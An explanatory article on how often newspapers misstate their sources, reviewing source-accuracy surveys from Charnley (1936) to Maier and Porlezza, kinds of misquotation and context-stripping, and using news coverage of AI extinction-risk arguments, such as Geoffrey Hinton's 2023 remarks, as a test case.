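# How often the news misstates experts, with AI risk arguments as a test case

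## What counts as misstating an expert, and how is it measured?

News accuracy research is the study of how often news stories contain mistakes, and of what kind. Most of it uses *source-accuracy surveys*, a method that dates from 1936. A researcher sends a printed newspaper story to a person quoted or cited in it (the *source*) and asks that person to mark the errors. These surveys have usually covered American newspapers, and the sources have usually been politicians, officials and business people. The same questions apply to news about *AI risk arguments*, meaning arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Many of the sources for these stories are researchers, and much of what they say concerns events that have not happened.

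A source may object to what an article implies, as Geoffrey Hinton did in May 2023. Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies today's chatbots, had just resigned from Google. On 1 May the *New York Times* ran an interview in which its reporter Cade Metz wrote that Hinton had quit so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. Further down, Metz added that Hinton had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had left. Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) reproduced Hinton's Twitter post from the same day, which said that Metz "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google". Hinton wrote that he had actually left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company.

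Hinton disputed a motive that he thought readers would infer from Metz's story. He did not call any quotation false, and the reason Metz gave near the top is close to the one Hinton gave himself. It helps to ask separately whether the source said the words, whether the source holds the view, and whether a reader of the whole story would come away with a true picture, because a reporter can get one of these right and another wrong.

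*Source Control and Evaluation of Newspaper Inaccuracies*, by the journalism professor William Tillinghast (1982), compared what two newspapers in San Jose, California, printed in 1980 with what their sources said should have been printed. One source objected to a line saying that amateur gold-hunters could find about $30 worth a day "on the average". He insisted that he had called $30 the least they could find, but the reporter checked the notes and found "average" in them several times. They disagreed about which words he had used, and if he was right, the line is a *misquotation*, meaning that the words attributed to him differ from what he said.

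A fire captain had a different complaint. The printed story had him calling bottle rockets the major cause of fires in the metropolitan area, when he had meant only fires started by illegal fireworks. The words may all have been his, but omitting that limit made his claim much broader and so misstated his position.

A judge who had ordered a city to lift its ban on some fireworks accepted the facts and quotations in an article, but complained that its "tenor" made him look insensitive to the danger of fire. Letters, telephone calls and face-to-face confrontations followed. He thought the story misled readers without saying anything false. This is probably the more common way for news to go wrong, if MediaWell is right that wholly invented stories are rare and that many unreliable ones rest on real events with important facts changed or left out.

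### Charnley's survey

Mitchell Charnley had been a magazine editor before he taught journalism at the University of Minnesota. Critics liked to say that "the newspaper is always wrong", and Charnley, as Porlezza (2019), in *Accuracy in Journalism*, recounts, wanted evidence on which to discuss the charge. His procedure was simple enough that researchers still follow it:

1. He clipped 1,000 news items from three Minneapolis dailies.
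2. He identified people named in the items.
3. He mailed them the clippings with a questionnaire about inaccuracies.
4. He counted the errors they marked in the replies.

Charnley's published count covers 591 stories, according to a table from later work that the journalist Jonathan Stray reproduced. Craig Silverman wrote for Poynter (2012) that, besides spelling, Charnley asked whether comments had appeared out of context, and that one of his error types was "meaning".

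Researchers report two figures. The *error rate* is the share of surveyed stories in which the source marked at least one error. The other is the average number of errors per story. A wrong street number and a reversed opinion each count as one error in both figures.

Later researchers tightened the procedure. In *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012) took 200 articles from each of ten regional dailies. They used only signed articles, left out wire-service copy, and approached no source more than once. They sent the main source of each article a copy with a six-page questionnaire, by email where possible, and a second one if two weeks passed without a reply. Sources ticked types of error on a list and scored the severity from 1 (minor) to 7 (major), which helps distinguish a wrong street number from a reversed opinion.

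Of the 1,000 Swiss sources, 504 replied, but only 154 of the 1,000 Italian sources did, and Porlezza and colleagues treated the Italian results as exploratory. A low response rate could bias the results in either direction. People with a grievance may be more willing to fill in a six-page questionnaire, or they may want nothing more to do with the newspaper.

Researchers ask sources to check stories because sources often know things that nobody in the newsroom knows, starting with their own names, jobs and opinions. Stray judges the method good at finding basic errors of fact, but adds that sources have their own agendas. One example comes from the *Daily Iowan*, a student newspaper whose editor mailed local stories to the people mentioned in them. Time reported that the most notable conclusion was that readers liked slanted stories as long as the slant favored them. William Blankenburg,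 who surveyed sources of two West Coast papers in 1967 and 1968, found that they were less critical of reporters they knew personally.

If the researcher sends the questionnaire to only one main source per story, it also misses experts who appear later in the story and scientists whose arguments the reporter describes without having spoken to them.

### Objective and subjective errors

In 1967 Fred Berry, working with sources of three dailies in the San Francisco Bay area, divided newspaper errors into two classes. An *objective error* is a mistake of checkable fact, such as a wrong name. A *subjective error* is a fault of judgement that misleads even if each fact is correct. According to Tillinghast's *Newspaper Errors* (1982), Berry classed misspellings, misquotes, and wrong times, dates, addresses, titles and numbers as objective errors. He classed omissions, overemphasis, underemphasis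 and faulty headlines as subjective errors.

The division works for most items because it follows how one would check them. A birth certificate can settle a dispute about age, but no document can settle whether a reporter should have mentioned a new school official's race so high in the story, a complaint Gary Lawrence and David Grey recorded in 1969. The official thought it overshadowed the qualifications for the post. The same story can also do well on one class and badly on the other. When Kent State University researchers surveyed people who had appeared on Cleveland television news, NewsLab reported that these sources found the facts mostly right but were much more critical of the stories' overall accuracy.

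Misquotation does not fit neatly into either class. What a person said is a fact that someone could in principle check, but most interviews leave only the reporter's notes and two people's memories, and the source tends to judge the printed words by what he meant. One San Jose police officer, explaining why the police would not name the customers of prostitutes, was quoted as saying "We're not talking about criminals". His version was that they were not *normal* criminals. Without a recording, nobody can tell whether the reporter dropped the word "normal", which would be a factual error, or the officer only thought it, in which case the quote was accurate but still gave readers the wrong idea of his view.

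Blankenburg noticed the difficulty in 1970, for headlines as well as quotations, and researchers have since resolved it in different ways. Tillinghast reviewed the misquotation complaints in his survey, decided that they were more matters of judgement than of fact, and reclassified the whole category as subjective. Porlezza and colleagues split the category, listing "misquoted" among the factual errors and "quotes distorted" among the subjective ones. A *distorted quotation* is one whose words may be right but whose cutting, context or framing changes the meaning. A source whose remark had lost its qualifier could therefore reasonably tick either box, or both. Porlezza and colleagues also counted wrong headlines as factual errors, whereas Berry counted them as subjective.

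In the surveys up to Tillinghast's, subjective errors make up between about half and about two-thirds of all marked errors, depending on whether misquotes count as objective or subjective. Anyone comparing "objective" errors across two surveys should therefore check first how each author classified misquotes.

Researchers disagree about how seriously to take subjective errors. Tillinghast concluded that much of what sources perceive as error is a difference of opinion with the reporter. Scott Maier, who led the largest American survey, wrote in a passage that Stray quotes that subjective errors "should not be dismissed as merely differences in opinion", because sources often rated them as worse than factual errors. But a high severity score shows that a source was annoyed, and the source may still have been wrong.

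Berry's category of subjective error probably mixes two kinds of complaint. "That is not my view" deserves more weight than "you left out my best point", because sources have authority over what they believe but no special authority over what belongs in the first paragraph. One San Jose organiser, for example, marked it as an error that a story left out the importance of the commemoration it covered, and an editor could fairly dismiss that complaint.

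### Records and recordings

Douglas Kocher and Eugene Shaw proposed in 1979 to measure accuracy without relying on the source's judgement. In their *record comparison*, the researcher names an official record in advance as a "verifiable certainty", such as a court file, council minutes or election returns, and checks the newspaper's account against it. The method catches wrong names, dates, sums and votes, including errors the source never noticed or didn't mind.

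Checking news stories against official records has limited reach because, as Porlezza and colleagues point out, most of the information in a story has no counterpart in those records. The record may also change after the paper gets its information. One San Jose source complained that a candidate had won by 480 votes, not the 318 in the paper, but the reporter maintained that 318 was correct when the paper got the figure. A researcher who used the final return as the record would have to decide whether to count 318 as an error.

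The limit is even tighter for experts, because no public register records scientists' opinions. A researcher could use a published paper or a signed statement as the record and check whether a reporter gave its figures and conditions correctly. An opinion given over the telephone would leave no record to check against. A story could also match the record on every point and still mislead in the way the fireworks judge described.

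Record comparison and source surveys measure different things. Porlezza, drawing on the media scholar Denis McQuail, notes that accuracy can mean agreement with independent records or with what the sources perceive. The two methods may therefore give different results for the same newspaper even if both work properly. Researchers in Ireland used both in 2009, surveying sources of 14 newspapers and separately fact-checking 54 items.

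A recording or transcript of the interview can establish the expert's exact words, which an official record usually cannot. A researcher could use it to find a misquotation, a dropped qualifier, or an answer that the reporter had attached to a different question. Tillinghast's study came close to this kind of check, since some of the reporters used their notes to answer complaints, but notes are one party's account of a conversation.

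Even a perfect transcript would not settle what an expert's position is. A San Jose physician, explaining why babies need seat belts, was reported as saying that a baby's head is much larger than the rest of its body. He had meant larger in proportion. He conceded that the wording might have been his own fault, and the reporter said it came straight from the notes. A transcript might well have cleared the reporter, but the article would still have misinformed readers about what the physician meant.

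An expert's position can also change after a recording is made. CNN reported that Hinton, in a 2021 commencement address, called the prospect of robots taking over "a very long way off". By May 2023 he was telling the *Times* that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were decades away. A reporter who presented the 2021 line as his current view that month would have quoted the recording accurately but misstated his position.

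To test whether a story as a whole misleads, a researcher has to study its readers. Meyer did something like this in *News reporter bias*, a case study that compared an audience's response to a television debate with its response to a newspaper account of the debate. This design works only when people can watch the original, so it suits lectures, public hearings and podcasts, where experts now say a good deal of what reporters quote, but not private interviews.

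### Why AI risk arguments are a demanding test

AI risk arguments are hard cases for all of these methods. They are usually conditional. In Metz's account, Hinton worried partly about what happens as people let AI systems run code that the systems have written themselves, and an editor who cut that condition would misstate him, as happened to the fire captain. Many of the arguments are also probabilistic. A researcher may offer an *extinction estimate*, the probability he or she gives to AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and a headline can turn a one-in-ten chance into a firm prediction even if the article gives the number correctly. The experts also disagree. Metz wrote that many others in the field, including students and colleagues of Hinton's, called the threat hypothetical. There is no official record that settles who is right, and asking the sources may not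 help much either. In San Jose, some sources marked other people's statements in the same story as errors. If a story correctly quoted an AI researcher and a critic, each could mark the other's statement as wrong, and a survey of both would count two errors.

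## How often do sources find errors, and do reporters agree?

Sources have marked at least one error in about half the stories researchers sent them. Scott Maier, of the University of Oregon, compiled the main American surveys in a table that Stray reproduced, with error rates from 41% to 61%. Charles Brown's 1965 survey of sources for 42 weekly papers in Oklahoma found the lowest rate. Porlezza suggests that weeklies may have done better because they had more time. Hal Marshall surveyed sources of two competing papers in Tucson, Arizona, and found the same errors in both. Maier ran the two most recent American surveys, one at the Raleigh *News & Observer* in North Carolina and the other at 14 newspapers across the country. The last two rows come from the Swiss and Italian survey by Porlezza and colleagues.

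| Year | Researcher | Newspapers | Stories returned | Errors per story | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | Charnley | three Minneapolis dailies | 591 | 0.77 | 46% |
| 1965 | Brown | 42 Oklahoma weeklies | 143 | 0.86 | 41% |
| 1967 | Berry | three San Francisco Bay area dailies | 270 | 1.52 | 54% |
| 1968 | Blankenburg | two West Coast dailies | 332 | 1.17 | 60% |
| 1974 | Marshall | two Tucson papers | 267 | 1.12 | 52% |
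| 1980 | Tillinghast | two San Jose dailies | 270 | 0.91 | 47% |
| 1999 | Maier | Raleigh *News & Observer* | 286 | 1.13 | 55% |
| 2005 | Maier | 14 American dailies | 3,287 | 1.36 | 61% |
| 2012 | Porlezza and colleagues | five Swiss dailies | 504 | not given | 60% (factual errors only) |
| 2012 | Porlezza and colleagues | five Italian dailies | 154 | not given | 52% (factual errors only) |

Some of these years are fieldwork dates and others are publication dates. The Swiss and Italian percentages leave out subjective errors, so the right American comparison is Maier's 48% for objective errors, not his 61%. The two kinds of figure are easy to confuse, and Porlezza's own overview of the field lists the 60% and the 61% in one column.

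In most of the surveys, stories with errors averaged about two each, calculated by dividing the errors per story by the share of stories with errors. The average was lowest in Charnley's survey, at 1.7, and highest in Berry's, at 2.8.

Two error rates have been published for Maier's Raleigh survey. His 2005 table gives 55%, but John Solomon's *Newspaper Errors* (2002), a report for the American radio programme *On the Media*, gives 59% of articles printed in early 1999. In another version of the report, Solomon mentions 262 sources who had found mistakes. They cannot all come from the 286 stories in Maier's table, because that would make the error rate 92%. If 262 is 59% of the total, Maier had about 444 stories. He therefore seems to have used a smaller set for the table, perhaps to match the earlier surveys, though neither the table nor the broadcast explains the difference.

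The figure of 59% has also been reported for the 14-newspaper survey. Stray gives it near the top of his article but gives 61% further down. The 59% may come from Maier's collaborator Philip Meyer, who classified the errors in the same data differently and, according to Porlezza and colleagues, got somewhat different rates.

### Maier's survey of 14 newspapers

Maier's larger survey was part of an investigation by Meyer into newspaper quality and profits. The Knight Foundation, which funds journalism projects, paid for the survey. The researchers chose places where the foundation already had data on how much local people trusted their newspaper. The project's web page, Carolina Data Desk's *Status Report* (2004), lists completed surveys for 22 newspapers in 20 cities. Maier's 2005 paper covers 14 of them, from the *Miami Herald* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* down to the *Aberdeen American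 News* in South Dakota.

The researchers mailed a four-page questionnaire to 400 sources in each market, according to Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007). Detroit and Philadelphia each had two papers in the sample, so the 14 papers covered 12 markets, and Maier sent out 4,800 stories in total. He sought replies with an email invitation, a reminder postcard and up to three copies of the questionnaire. Sources returned 3,287 stories, or 68%.

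Sources marked an error of some kind in 61% of these stories, an objective error in 48% and a subjective error in 46.5%, so about a third of the stories had both kinds. About 14% had only objective errors and 13% only subjective ones. The share with an objective error ranged from 42% to 57% across the 14 newspapers.

Maier counted misquotations and wrong headlines as objective errors, and these were the two most common types. Tillinghast would have called both subjective. Stray's summary, that about half of American newspaper stories contained a "simple factual error", is therefore too strong. The errors were also mostly small. The sources, who had the most reason to mind them, rated their severity at 2.8 out of 7 on average.

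Several accounts of the survey contain errors. American Journalism Review reported that 4,800 sources had judged 400 stories. European Journalism Observatory's *More errors in US newspapers* (2006) attributed the whole 61% error rate to factual inaccuracies. Porlezza's overview says the rate is based on 4,800 stories, although sources never returned surveys for 1,513 of them.

Those missing 1,513 replies could change the result a good deal. Sources found errors in about 2,005 of the stories they returned. If none of the silent sources had found an error, the rate for all 4,800 stories would be 42%. If every one of them had, it would be 73%. The same arithmetic works for the other surveys with a known number of stories sent:

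| Survey | Sent | Returned | Rate among replies | If no silent source had found an error | If every silent source had |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charnley | 1,000 | 591 | 46% | 27% | 68% |
| Tillinghast | 496 | 270 | 47% | 26% | 71% |
| Maier, any error | 4,800 | 3,287 | 61% | 42% | 73% |
| Maier, objective errors | 4,800 | 3,287 | 48% | 33% | 64% |
| Swiss, factual errors | 1,000 | 504 | 60% | 30% | 80% |
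| Italian, factual errors | 1,000 | 154 | 52% | 8% | 93% |

Neither extreme is likely. If the sources who didn't reply to Maier's survey had found errors half as often as those who did, the overall rate would be 51%, so "about half" would still be right despite a fairly strong bias. The limits for Italy are so far apart that the survey barely narrows down how often Italian newspapers err. All of these limits also assume that every error a source marked was a real one, though some may not have been.

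### Switzerland, Italy and Ireland

Porlezza and colleagues found the highest error rate in Switzerland, though they had expected it in Italy, where they thought journalism was less professionalised. Swiss sources marked factual errors in 60% of stories and subjective errors in 55.5%, both well above the American figures. The best of the five Swiss papers had factual errors in 57% of its stories, no better than the worst of Maier's 14 papers.

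The researchers still declined to conclude that Swiss newspapers are less accurate, and that caution seems right. They had surveyed only five papers, and Swiss sources may be stricter. Swiss sources marked more errors than American sources did but rated them as less severe (2.5 against 2.8). They also trusted their newspapers more, rating their credibility at 5.5 out of 7, against 5.1 in the United States. Someone who expects a newspaper to be right may well report a small error that a more cynical reader would ignore.

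Editing could also explain part of the gap. At least two full-time editors traditionally review an American story before it appears, whereas reporters in Europe tend to review each other's work. The surveys also differed, in that the Swiss team sent one reminder and Maier sent two. If people with a complaint answer soonest, sending fewer reminders would raise the measured error rate.

In Italy, sources marked factual errors in 52% of stories and subjective errors in 56%. After only 5% of sources at a Sicilian paper replied, the researchers replaced another planned southern paper with a northern one. The sample therefore overrepresents the north, and the response rate was low.

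In 2009, Irish researchers surveyed sources and also fact-checked newspaper items themselves. Of the 134 sources who replied, only 3.4% rated the errors they found as serious or very serious. The researchers found at least one error in 29 (54%) of the 54 items they checked. The two results are compatible because most newspaper errors are small.

The fact-checkers did not appear in the stories and had no image to protect, yet the error rate they found is close to the rates that sources have reported elsewhere. It is therefore unlikely that sources imagine most of the errors they mark. But the fact-check covered only 54 items, so sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 40% to 67%. The checkers may also have caught different mistakes from the ones sources would have noticed.

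### What the San Jose reporters said

Most researchers took the source's word for what was an error, but Tillinghast gave 47 reporters in San Jose questionnaires about the specific complaints against their own stories. He excluded complaints about headlines, which reporters do not usually write, and that left 200 claimed errors.

The reporters disputed 78% of the claimed errors. They accepted 46% of the 84 objective claims but only 5% of the 116 subjective ones. They conceded, for example, that a loss reported as $250,000 was really $2.5 million, and that a strike the paper had dated to 1945 took place in 1953. One reporter accepted the complaint of a woman who hated being called "Ms." Another rejected the complaint of a man who described himself as the spokesman in a labour dispute, insisting that the man was the chief negotiator in practice, though not in title.

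Tillinghast's figures do not support his conclusion that, even by the reporters' own admission, readers would find mistakes in two out of every ten stories. Reporters accepted 22% of the claimed errors, or about 44. If each were in a different story, 44 of the 270 stories, or 16%, would contain an accepted error. Some stories probably had more than one, which would lower the share. If the accepted errors were clustered like the claimed ones, with about two per faulty story, the share would be around 8%.

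He seems to have read a share of claims as a share of stories. Reporters accepted about a fifth of the claims of error, but more than half of the stories had drawn no claims. His percentages are slightly inconsistent, and his breakdown by the reporters' age implies about 52 accepted claims instead of 44. Even with 52, at most 19% of the stories could have contained an agreed error.

Leaving out headlines, the 16% is an upper limit on errors that both the source and the reporter acknowledged. The actual error rate could be higher, because a reporter may deny a real mistake and a source may miss one.

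Tillinghast inferred that reporters had probably made more errors than they would admit, because those aged 36 or over accepted 40% of the claims against them, while younger ones accepted 14%. If the sources had been wrong about every disputed claim, he argued, reporters of all ages should have disputed claims at about the same rate. If all the reporters had accepted claims at the older reporters' rate, they would have acknowledged 80 errors, enough to affect up to 30% of the stories.

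This argument is reasonable, but it rests on little data. The 200 claims came from at most 47 reporters, an average of more than four each, so one candid or stubborn reporter could noticeably change a group's percentage. Older reporters may also have covered subjects in which errors are easier to prove. And experience did not always go with candour, since reporters who had worked for three or more newspapers accepted only 16% of claims, compared with 47% for those who had worked for one or two.

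### Whom to believe

Sources often have a stake in how a story turns out. When Tillinghast asked reporters to explain disputed claims, about 60% said the source was too involved in the events to see them clearly, and just under 40% thought the source might have a pet project to promote. Some of the complaints support the reporters' view. A church leader objected to a story in which former members described the group's rituals, because he thought the reporter had assumed they were telling the truth. Leaving out their accounts would presumably have pleased him, but readers would have been less informed.

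Sources in San Jose marked errors in 42% of the stories that relied on a single source and in 52% of those with several. Tillinghast's explanation was that a sole source has more control over the story and can keep contrary views out. Length could also explain some of the difference, since a longer story gives a reporter more chances to make a mistake. Stories with several sources are probably longer, and sources marked errors in 63% of stories over 20 inches long but only 40% of those under 10 inches.

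Sources who answer these surveys generally don't seem to hold grudges, though. In Maier's survey, more than a third said they were "eager" to help the newspaper again, and only 3% said they would be reluctant, compared with 1% in Switzerland. These figures cover only people who replied, so they may miss sources who had given up on the newspaper.

Porlezza and colleagues found that the more errors a source marked in a story, the less credible the source judged it. The correlation was −0.58 in the United States and −0.31 in Switzerland, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. They took this as a sign that errors damage trust, but a source who disliked a story from the start might also look harder for faults in it. The correlation can't distinguish between these explanations. If dislike does lead sources to mark more errors, the error rates are too high.

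Knowing the reporter made Blankenburg's sources more lenient. Most of these surveys covered local papers, whose reporters deal with the same mayors and police officers again and again. A researcher who speaks once by phone to a national reporter has no such relationship, so the surveys may understate how many errors that researcher would mark.

Reporters also have reputations to protect. A founder of MediaBugs, a service through which readers could report errors, wrote in MediaShift (2011) about often showing journalists these error rates. Many were astonished, and their excuses began with "those aren't real errors". Maier wrote in Nieman Reports that newspapers hesitate to admit errors partly out of unwillingness to recognise how many there are. Journalists may see errors differently when the story is about them. Karen Jurgensen, then the editor of *USA Today*, told Solomon that virtually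 every story about her appointment had contained an error, and that the record had hardly improved in the three years since.

It therefore makes little sense to always side with sources or always side with reporters. In Tillinghast's examples of factual complaints, reporters conceded all but one of the errors when the information was about the source or had come from the source. They disputed most of the alleged errors in information from elsewhere. This is roughly what we would expect if sources know their own affairs best. Reporters rejected 95% of complaints about emphasis and tone, but their rejections don't settle who was right any more than the complaints do.

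The share of local newspaper stories containing a real error is probably well above the 16% that San Jose reporters could have conceded and somewhat below the 61% in Maier's survey. The Irish fact-check suggests the upper part of that range. Readers seem to notice only a fraction of these errors. In a 1999 survey by the American Society of Newspaper Editors, nearly a quarter of people said they saw factual errors in their newspaper at least once a week. Far more would have said so if readers could recognise an error in every second story.

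### Has the rate risen?

American surveys do not show a steady rise in error rates. Blankenburg found 60% in 1968, and Tillinghast found 47% twelve years later. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl wrote that more than 70 years of American research had documented rising error rates, and the European Journalism Observatory article drew the same conclusion by comparing Charnley's 46% with Maier's later 61%. A straight line through all eight American figures rises by a little under two percentage points a decade, but figures this scattered would show at least as strong a trend, up or down, about one time in seven by chance.

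Researchers also changed what they asked. Berry's list of subjective errors dates from 1967, and sources who are asked about more kinds of error will probably report more errors. Without the subjective errors, Maier's rate is 48%, almost the same as Charnley's 46%, so Stray thinks the rate has held about steady. Even this comparison is rough, because Charnley's sources most often reported errors of "meaning", which Berry is unlikely to have called objective.

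The choice of stories could produce differences as large as any in the table. In San Jose, sources marked errors in 32% of stories on specialised subjects such as education and transport, and in nearly 63% of general-interest stories. That gap is wider than the difference between the lowest and highest rates in the American surveys. A researcher who sampled more general news would find a higher error rate at the same newspaper.

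A better test would be to survey the same newspaper again with the same questions. The *San Jose Mercury News*, successor to the two papers that Tillinghast studied, was one of Maier's 14, so its individual error rate would be informative, but Porlezza and colleagues give only the range across all 14 papers. The surveys differ from one another, and on present evidence nobody can say with confidence that newspapers became less accurate between 1936 and 2005.

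Nobody appears to have published a source-accuracy survey of national or online news between 2015 and 2026. The latest source survey in Porlezza's 2019 overview is the Swiss and Italian one, whose fieldwork dates from 2008, though the overview may have missed a small or local study. The widely quoted 61% comes from American regional print newspapers more than twenty years ago, and anyone who applies it to a national website today is guessing that the differences don't matter.

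Some researchers have checked the text of online news instead of asking the people in it about errors. A 2017 study by Beede and Mulnix, as summarised by NewsLab, looked at spelling and grammar in digital news and found error rates between 10% and 15% across news sources, with Fox News lowest at 5%. These rates are not comparable to those in the table, because finding a misspelt word takes no knowledge of the subject, and a story with perfect spelling can still report the opposite of a scientist's view.

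### Whether coverage follows policy

Errors in single stories may matter less if people can learn what is happening from the coverage as a whole. Wlezien and Soroka (2022), in *Media Coverage Isn’t as Bad as You Might Think*, tested this for American federal spending. They collected sentences about defence spending from major newspapers and television networks and used a computer to pick out those that suggested a rise or a fall. They combined these for each fiscal year into a "media policy signal", which indicates what an attentive reader could have learned about the direction of spending, and compared it with the actual change in the budget.

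Over nearly 40 years, coverage of defence spending followed the budget closely. Coverage of welfare and health spending also followed it fairly well, but coverage of spending on education and the environment matched it much less closely.

Accuracy varied a good deal by outlet. MediaWell's *Just How Accurate Are American News Media?* (2022), by the same two researchers, scores 17 newspapers and six television networks, mostly from 1995 on. A score of 1 means a very strong connection between coverage and spending, and a score near 0 means hardly any. The *Houston Chronicle* and the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* scored high on defence, welfare and health combined, while the *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette* and the *Minneapolis Star-Tribune* were only minimally accurate. Soroka and Wlezien picked these three subjects, which they call a kind of best case, because earlier work showed the public responding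 to changes in them, which could hardly happen without some accurate news.

A good record on one subject also doesn't carry over to another. Fox News and MSNBC were among the more accurate networks on spending, and CBS was among the less accurate. But when the two researchers compared six networks' coverage of unemployment between 1999 and 2020 with the official rate, CBS was the most accurate and Fox and MSNBC were the least. They describe that analysis in a collection of essays that Soroka (2023) introduces in *Measuring Media Accuracy*.

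This standard of accuracy is almost independent of the one in the source surveys. A newspaper could misspell a general's name in every story about the defence budget and still give readers the right idea of where spending was going. It could also mislead readers by its choice of what to cover, even if every source approved every word. Kasper Welbers, in the same collection, linked *Guardian* coverage from 2006 to 2018 to a database of terrorist attacks. The total coverage reflected the number of attacks in each country reasonably well, but an attack in North America, Europe or Australia got far more attention than one elsewhere, an imbalance that no source would find by checking a single story.

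The method needs a reliable measure of what the news is about. Budgets and unemployment have one, but Soroka and Wlezien note that national security does not, since it is hard to say how much of it a country has. The chance that AI will cause a catastrophe is at least as hard to measure. A researcher could instead compare the extinction estimates in the news with the spread of estimates that experts give in surveys. This would show whether the news represents expert opinion fairly, even if the experts are wrong.

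## In what ways, and why, are quotations and positions distorted?

Sources complain more often about how a story quotes them than about wrong names, dates or numbers. Porlezza and colleagues list the share of stories in which sources marked each fault, and the fault's average severity on the seven-point scale, for Maier's 14 American newspapers and the five Swiss ones. The table shows the faults that can misstate a person's views, with misspellings and wrong names for comparison.

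| Fault | US stories | US severity | Swiss stories | Swiss severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential information missing | 27.9% | 3.0 | 34.5% | 2.7 |
| Quotes distorted | 21.3% | 2.9 | 28.0% | 2.6 |
| Misquoted | 21.0% | 3.0 | 26.5% | 2.5 |
| Story sensationalised | 18.3% | 3.2 | 21.0% | 2.7 |
| Headline wrong | 14.7% | 3.1 | 26.6% | 2.4 |
| Numbers misleading | 12.7% | 3.1 | 14.3% | 2.7 |
| Story understated | 10.6% | 2.9 | 4.7% | 2.0 |
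| Misspelling | 10.0% | 1.9 | 12.9% | 1.7 |
| Name wrong | 3.4% | 3.1 | 8.0% | 3.6 |

A source could tick both quotation faults for one story, so the two rows may overlap. The share of American stories with at least one quotation fault is therefore between 21.3%, if the overlap was as large as possible, and 42.3%, if there was none. It would be 38% if the two complaints were unrelated, but one bad quotation can easily prompt both, so the true share is probably lower, perhaps around 30%. For Switzerland, the range is 28% to 54.5%.

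Porlezza and colleagues describe misquotations and wrong headlines as among the least serious factual errors. That fits the Swiss scores, but American sources rated a wrong headline as serious as a wrong name, and a misquotation almost as serious. They rated sensationalism as slightly more serious than any of these.

Sources also complained of sensationalism more often than of understatement, nearly twice as often in the United States and more than four times as often in Switzerland. Their interests may explain some of this, since people who look bad in a story have a reason to call it exaggerated. But people with a project to promote have a reason to call a story understated, and they seem to have complained less.

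### Types of distortion

Adrienne Lehrer, a linguist at the University of Arizona, checked printed quotations against tapes in the 1980s, and the Deseret News reported some of the altered words she found. One newspaper writer changed a speaker's "greenery" to "landscaping", which few people would mind. Another writer changed "Spanish" to "Mexican", which could easily make a true statement false.

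Dropping a qualifier can make a claim broader or more certain, even if every other word is kept. The San Jose fire captain, for instance, had limited his claim about bottle rockets to fires started by illegal fireworks. Tillinghast also describes a judge who was reported as indicating that an offender's term would be at least five years. The judge objected that he could not say what the term would be, only what he hoped. Tillinghast lists five complaints of this kind, and reporters conceded three, including these two.

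All five came from people speaking about their own field: a fire captain, a tree specialist, a judge, a physician and a police officer. Tillinghast thinks the omissions could make them look bad at their jobs. Experts may also use more qualifiers that can be left out, since much of expertise is knowing where a claim stops being true.

Dropping a qualifier can also misstate a government's policy. In March 2003 American media quoted the French president, Jacques Chirac, as saying that France would vote no on war in Iraq "regardless of the circumstances". Walton and Macagno (2009), in *Wrenching from Context*, point out that the quotation cut off his reason, that France saw no grounds for war "this evening". They argue that the cut made his policy look more rigid than it was. His wording was strong, though, and a reporter could fairly say he had invited the misreading.

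Reporters can also change a claim by paraphrasing it. The adviser to a college newspaper in San Jose complained that he had spoken only of beer and wine advertisements, but the reporter wrote that his staff was considering "liquor and tobacco ads". The reporter replied that beer, wine and liquor were "all in the same alcoholic bag", which doesn't explain why the story mentioned tobacco. In another case, a public works director said some reservoirs would be finished in "late September". The reporter wrote "summer", and a city councilman insisted on "fall".

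Reporters rejected all five complaints about paraphrases that Tillinghast lists. They may have found omissions easier to admit because the missing word was in their notes, whereas a paraphrase is their own reading of the notes. A paraphrase can also end up in quotation marks. Al Gore said in 1999 that he "took the initiative in creating the Internet", referring to his work in Congress, and people have mocked him ever since for supposedly saying that he "invented" it.

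Removing context can reverse the meaning of a nearly exact quotation. In 2008 a CNN interviewer told Sarah Palin, then the Republican candidate for vice president, that a *National Review* writer could not tell whether she was "incompetent, stupid, unqualified, corrupt, or all of the above". But the writer had begun the sentence with "Watching press coverage" and was criticising the journalists. Matthew McGlone, a communication researcher who wrote about this practice in 2005, calls it *contextomy*. Every quotation omits most of its context, so McGlone locates the fault in omitting the nearby words that would have shown what the speaker meant.

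Some cuts do little harm. When President Lyndon Johnson signed a health research bill in 1965, he quoted Thomas Jefferson's line that the care of human life and happiness is the only legitimate object of good government. He left out the words "and not their destruction", which show that Jefferson was talking about keeping the peace. Walton and Macagno agree that the omission distorted Jefferson's statement but hesitate to call it a fallacy.

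Sometimes one person's words or claims are attributed to another. In 1989 Claudine Schneider, a member of Congress, told a gathering of Republicans that Vice-President Dan Quayle regretted not having studied Latin harder before his tour of Latin America. She then admitted that she was joking, but several publications reported the remark as Quayle's. In the 1996 election campaign, a Republican press aide quoted Gore as saying "there is no proven link between smoking and lung cancer". Gore had been describing what some tobacco company scientists claimed, and had gone on to say that smoking does cause lung cancer.

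Even the fuller version of Gore's sentence that Walton and Macagno print depends on an insertion, the words "some tobacco company scientists" in square brackets. The brackets show that someone added the words, but not what Gore said in their place, so readers have to trust that the editor identified the right people. If the editor guessed wrong, the quotation would make Gore appear to accuse people he didn't mean.

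A headline can be stronger than anything the source said. The Dutch politician Wim Kok once suggested, in a speech about hard-to-fill jobs, that there might be a kind of national service in social welfare, like military service. The next day a newspaper ran the headline "Kok wants forced labour!" across seven columns. A Ku Klux Klan member in Southern California who was running for office objected when a San Jose paper's headline called him a "Klan candidate". He admitted that he was both a Klansman and a candidate, but readers could have taken the headline to mean that the Klan had nominated him.

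### Printed quotations and recordings

Shelby Coffey III, editor of the Los Angeles Times, said in the paper's *Wide Respect for Sanctity of the Spoken Word* that the words inside quotation marks "should be what the person said". Other editors described similar rules but admitted that altered quotations can be hard to detect.

Lehrer's tapes showed how often writers broke these rules. In national publications' reports of the 1984 presidential debates, 40% of the quotations were not verbatim. For Arizona newspaper reporters and writers for the university's publications, the figure was 90%. The debate reporters probably benefited from broadcasts and published transcripts.

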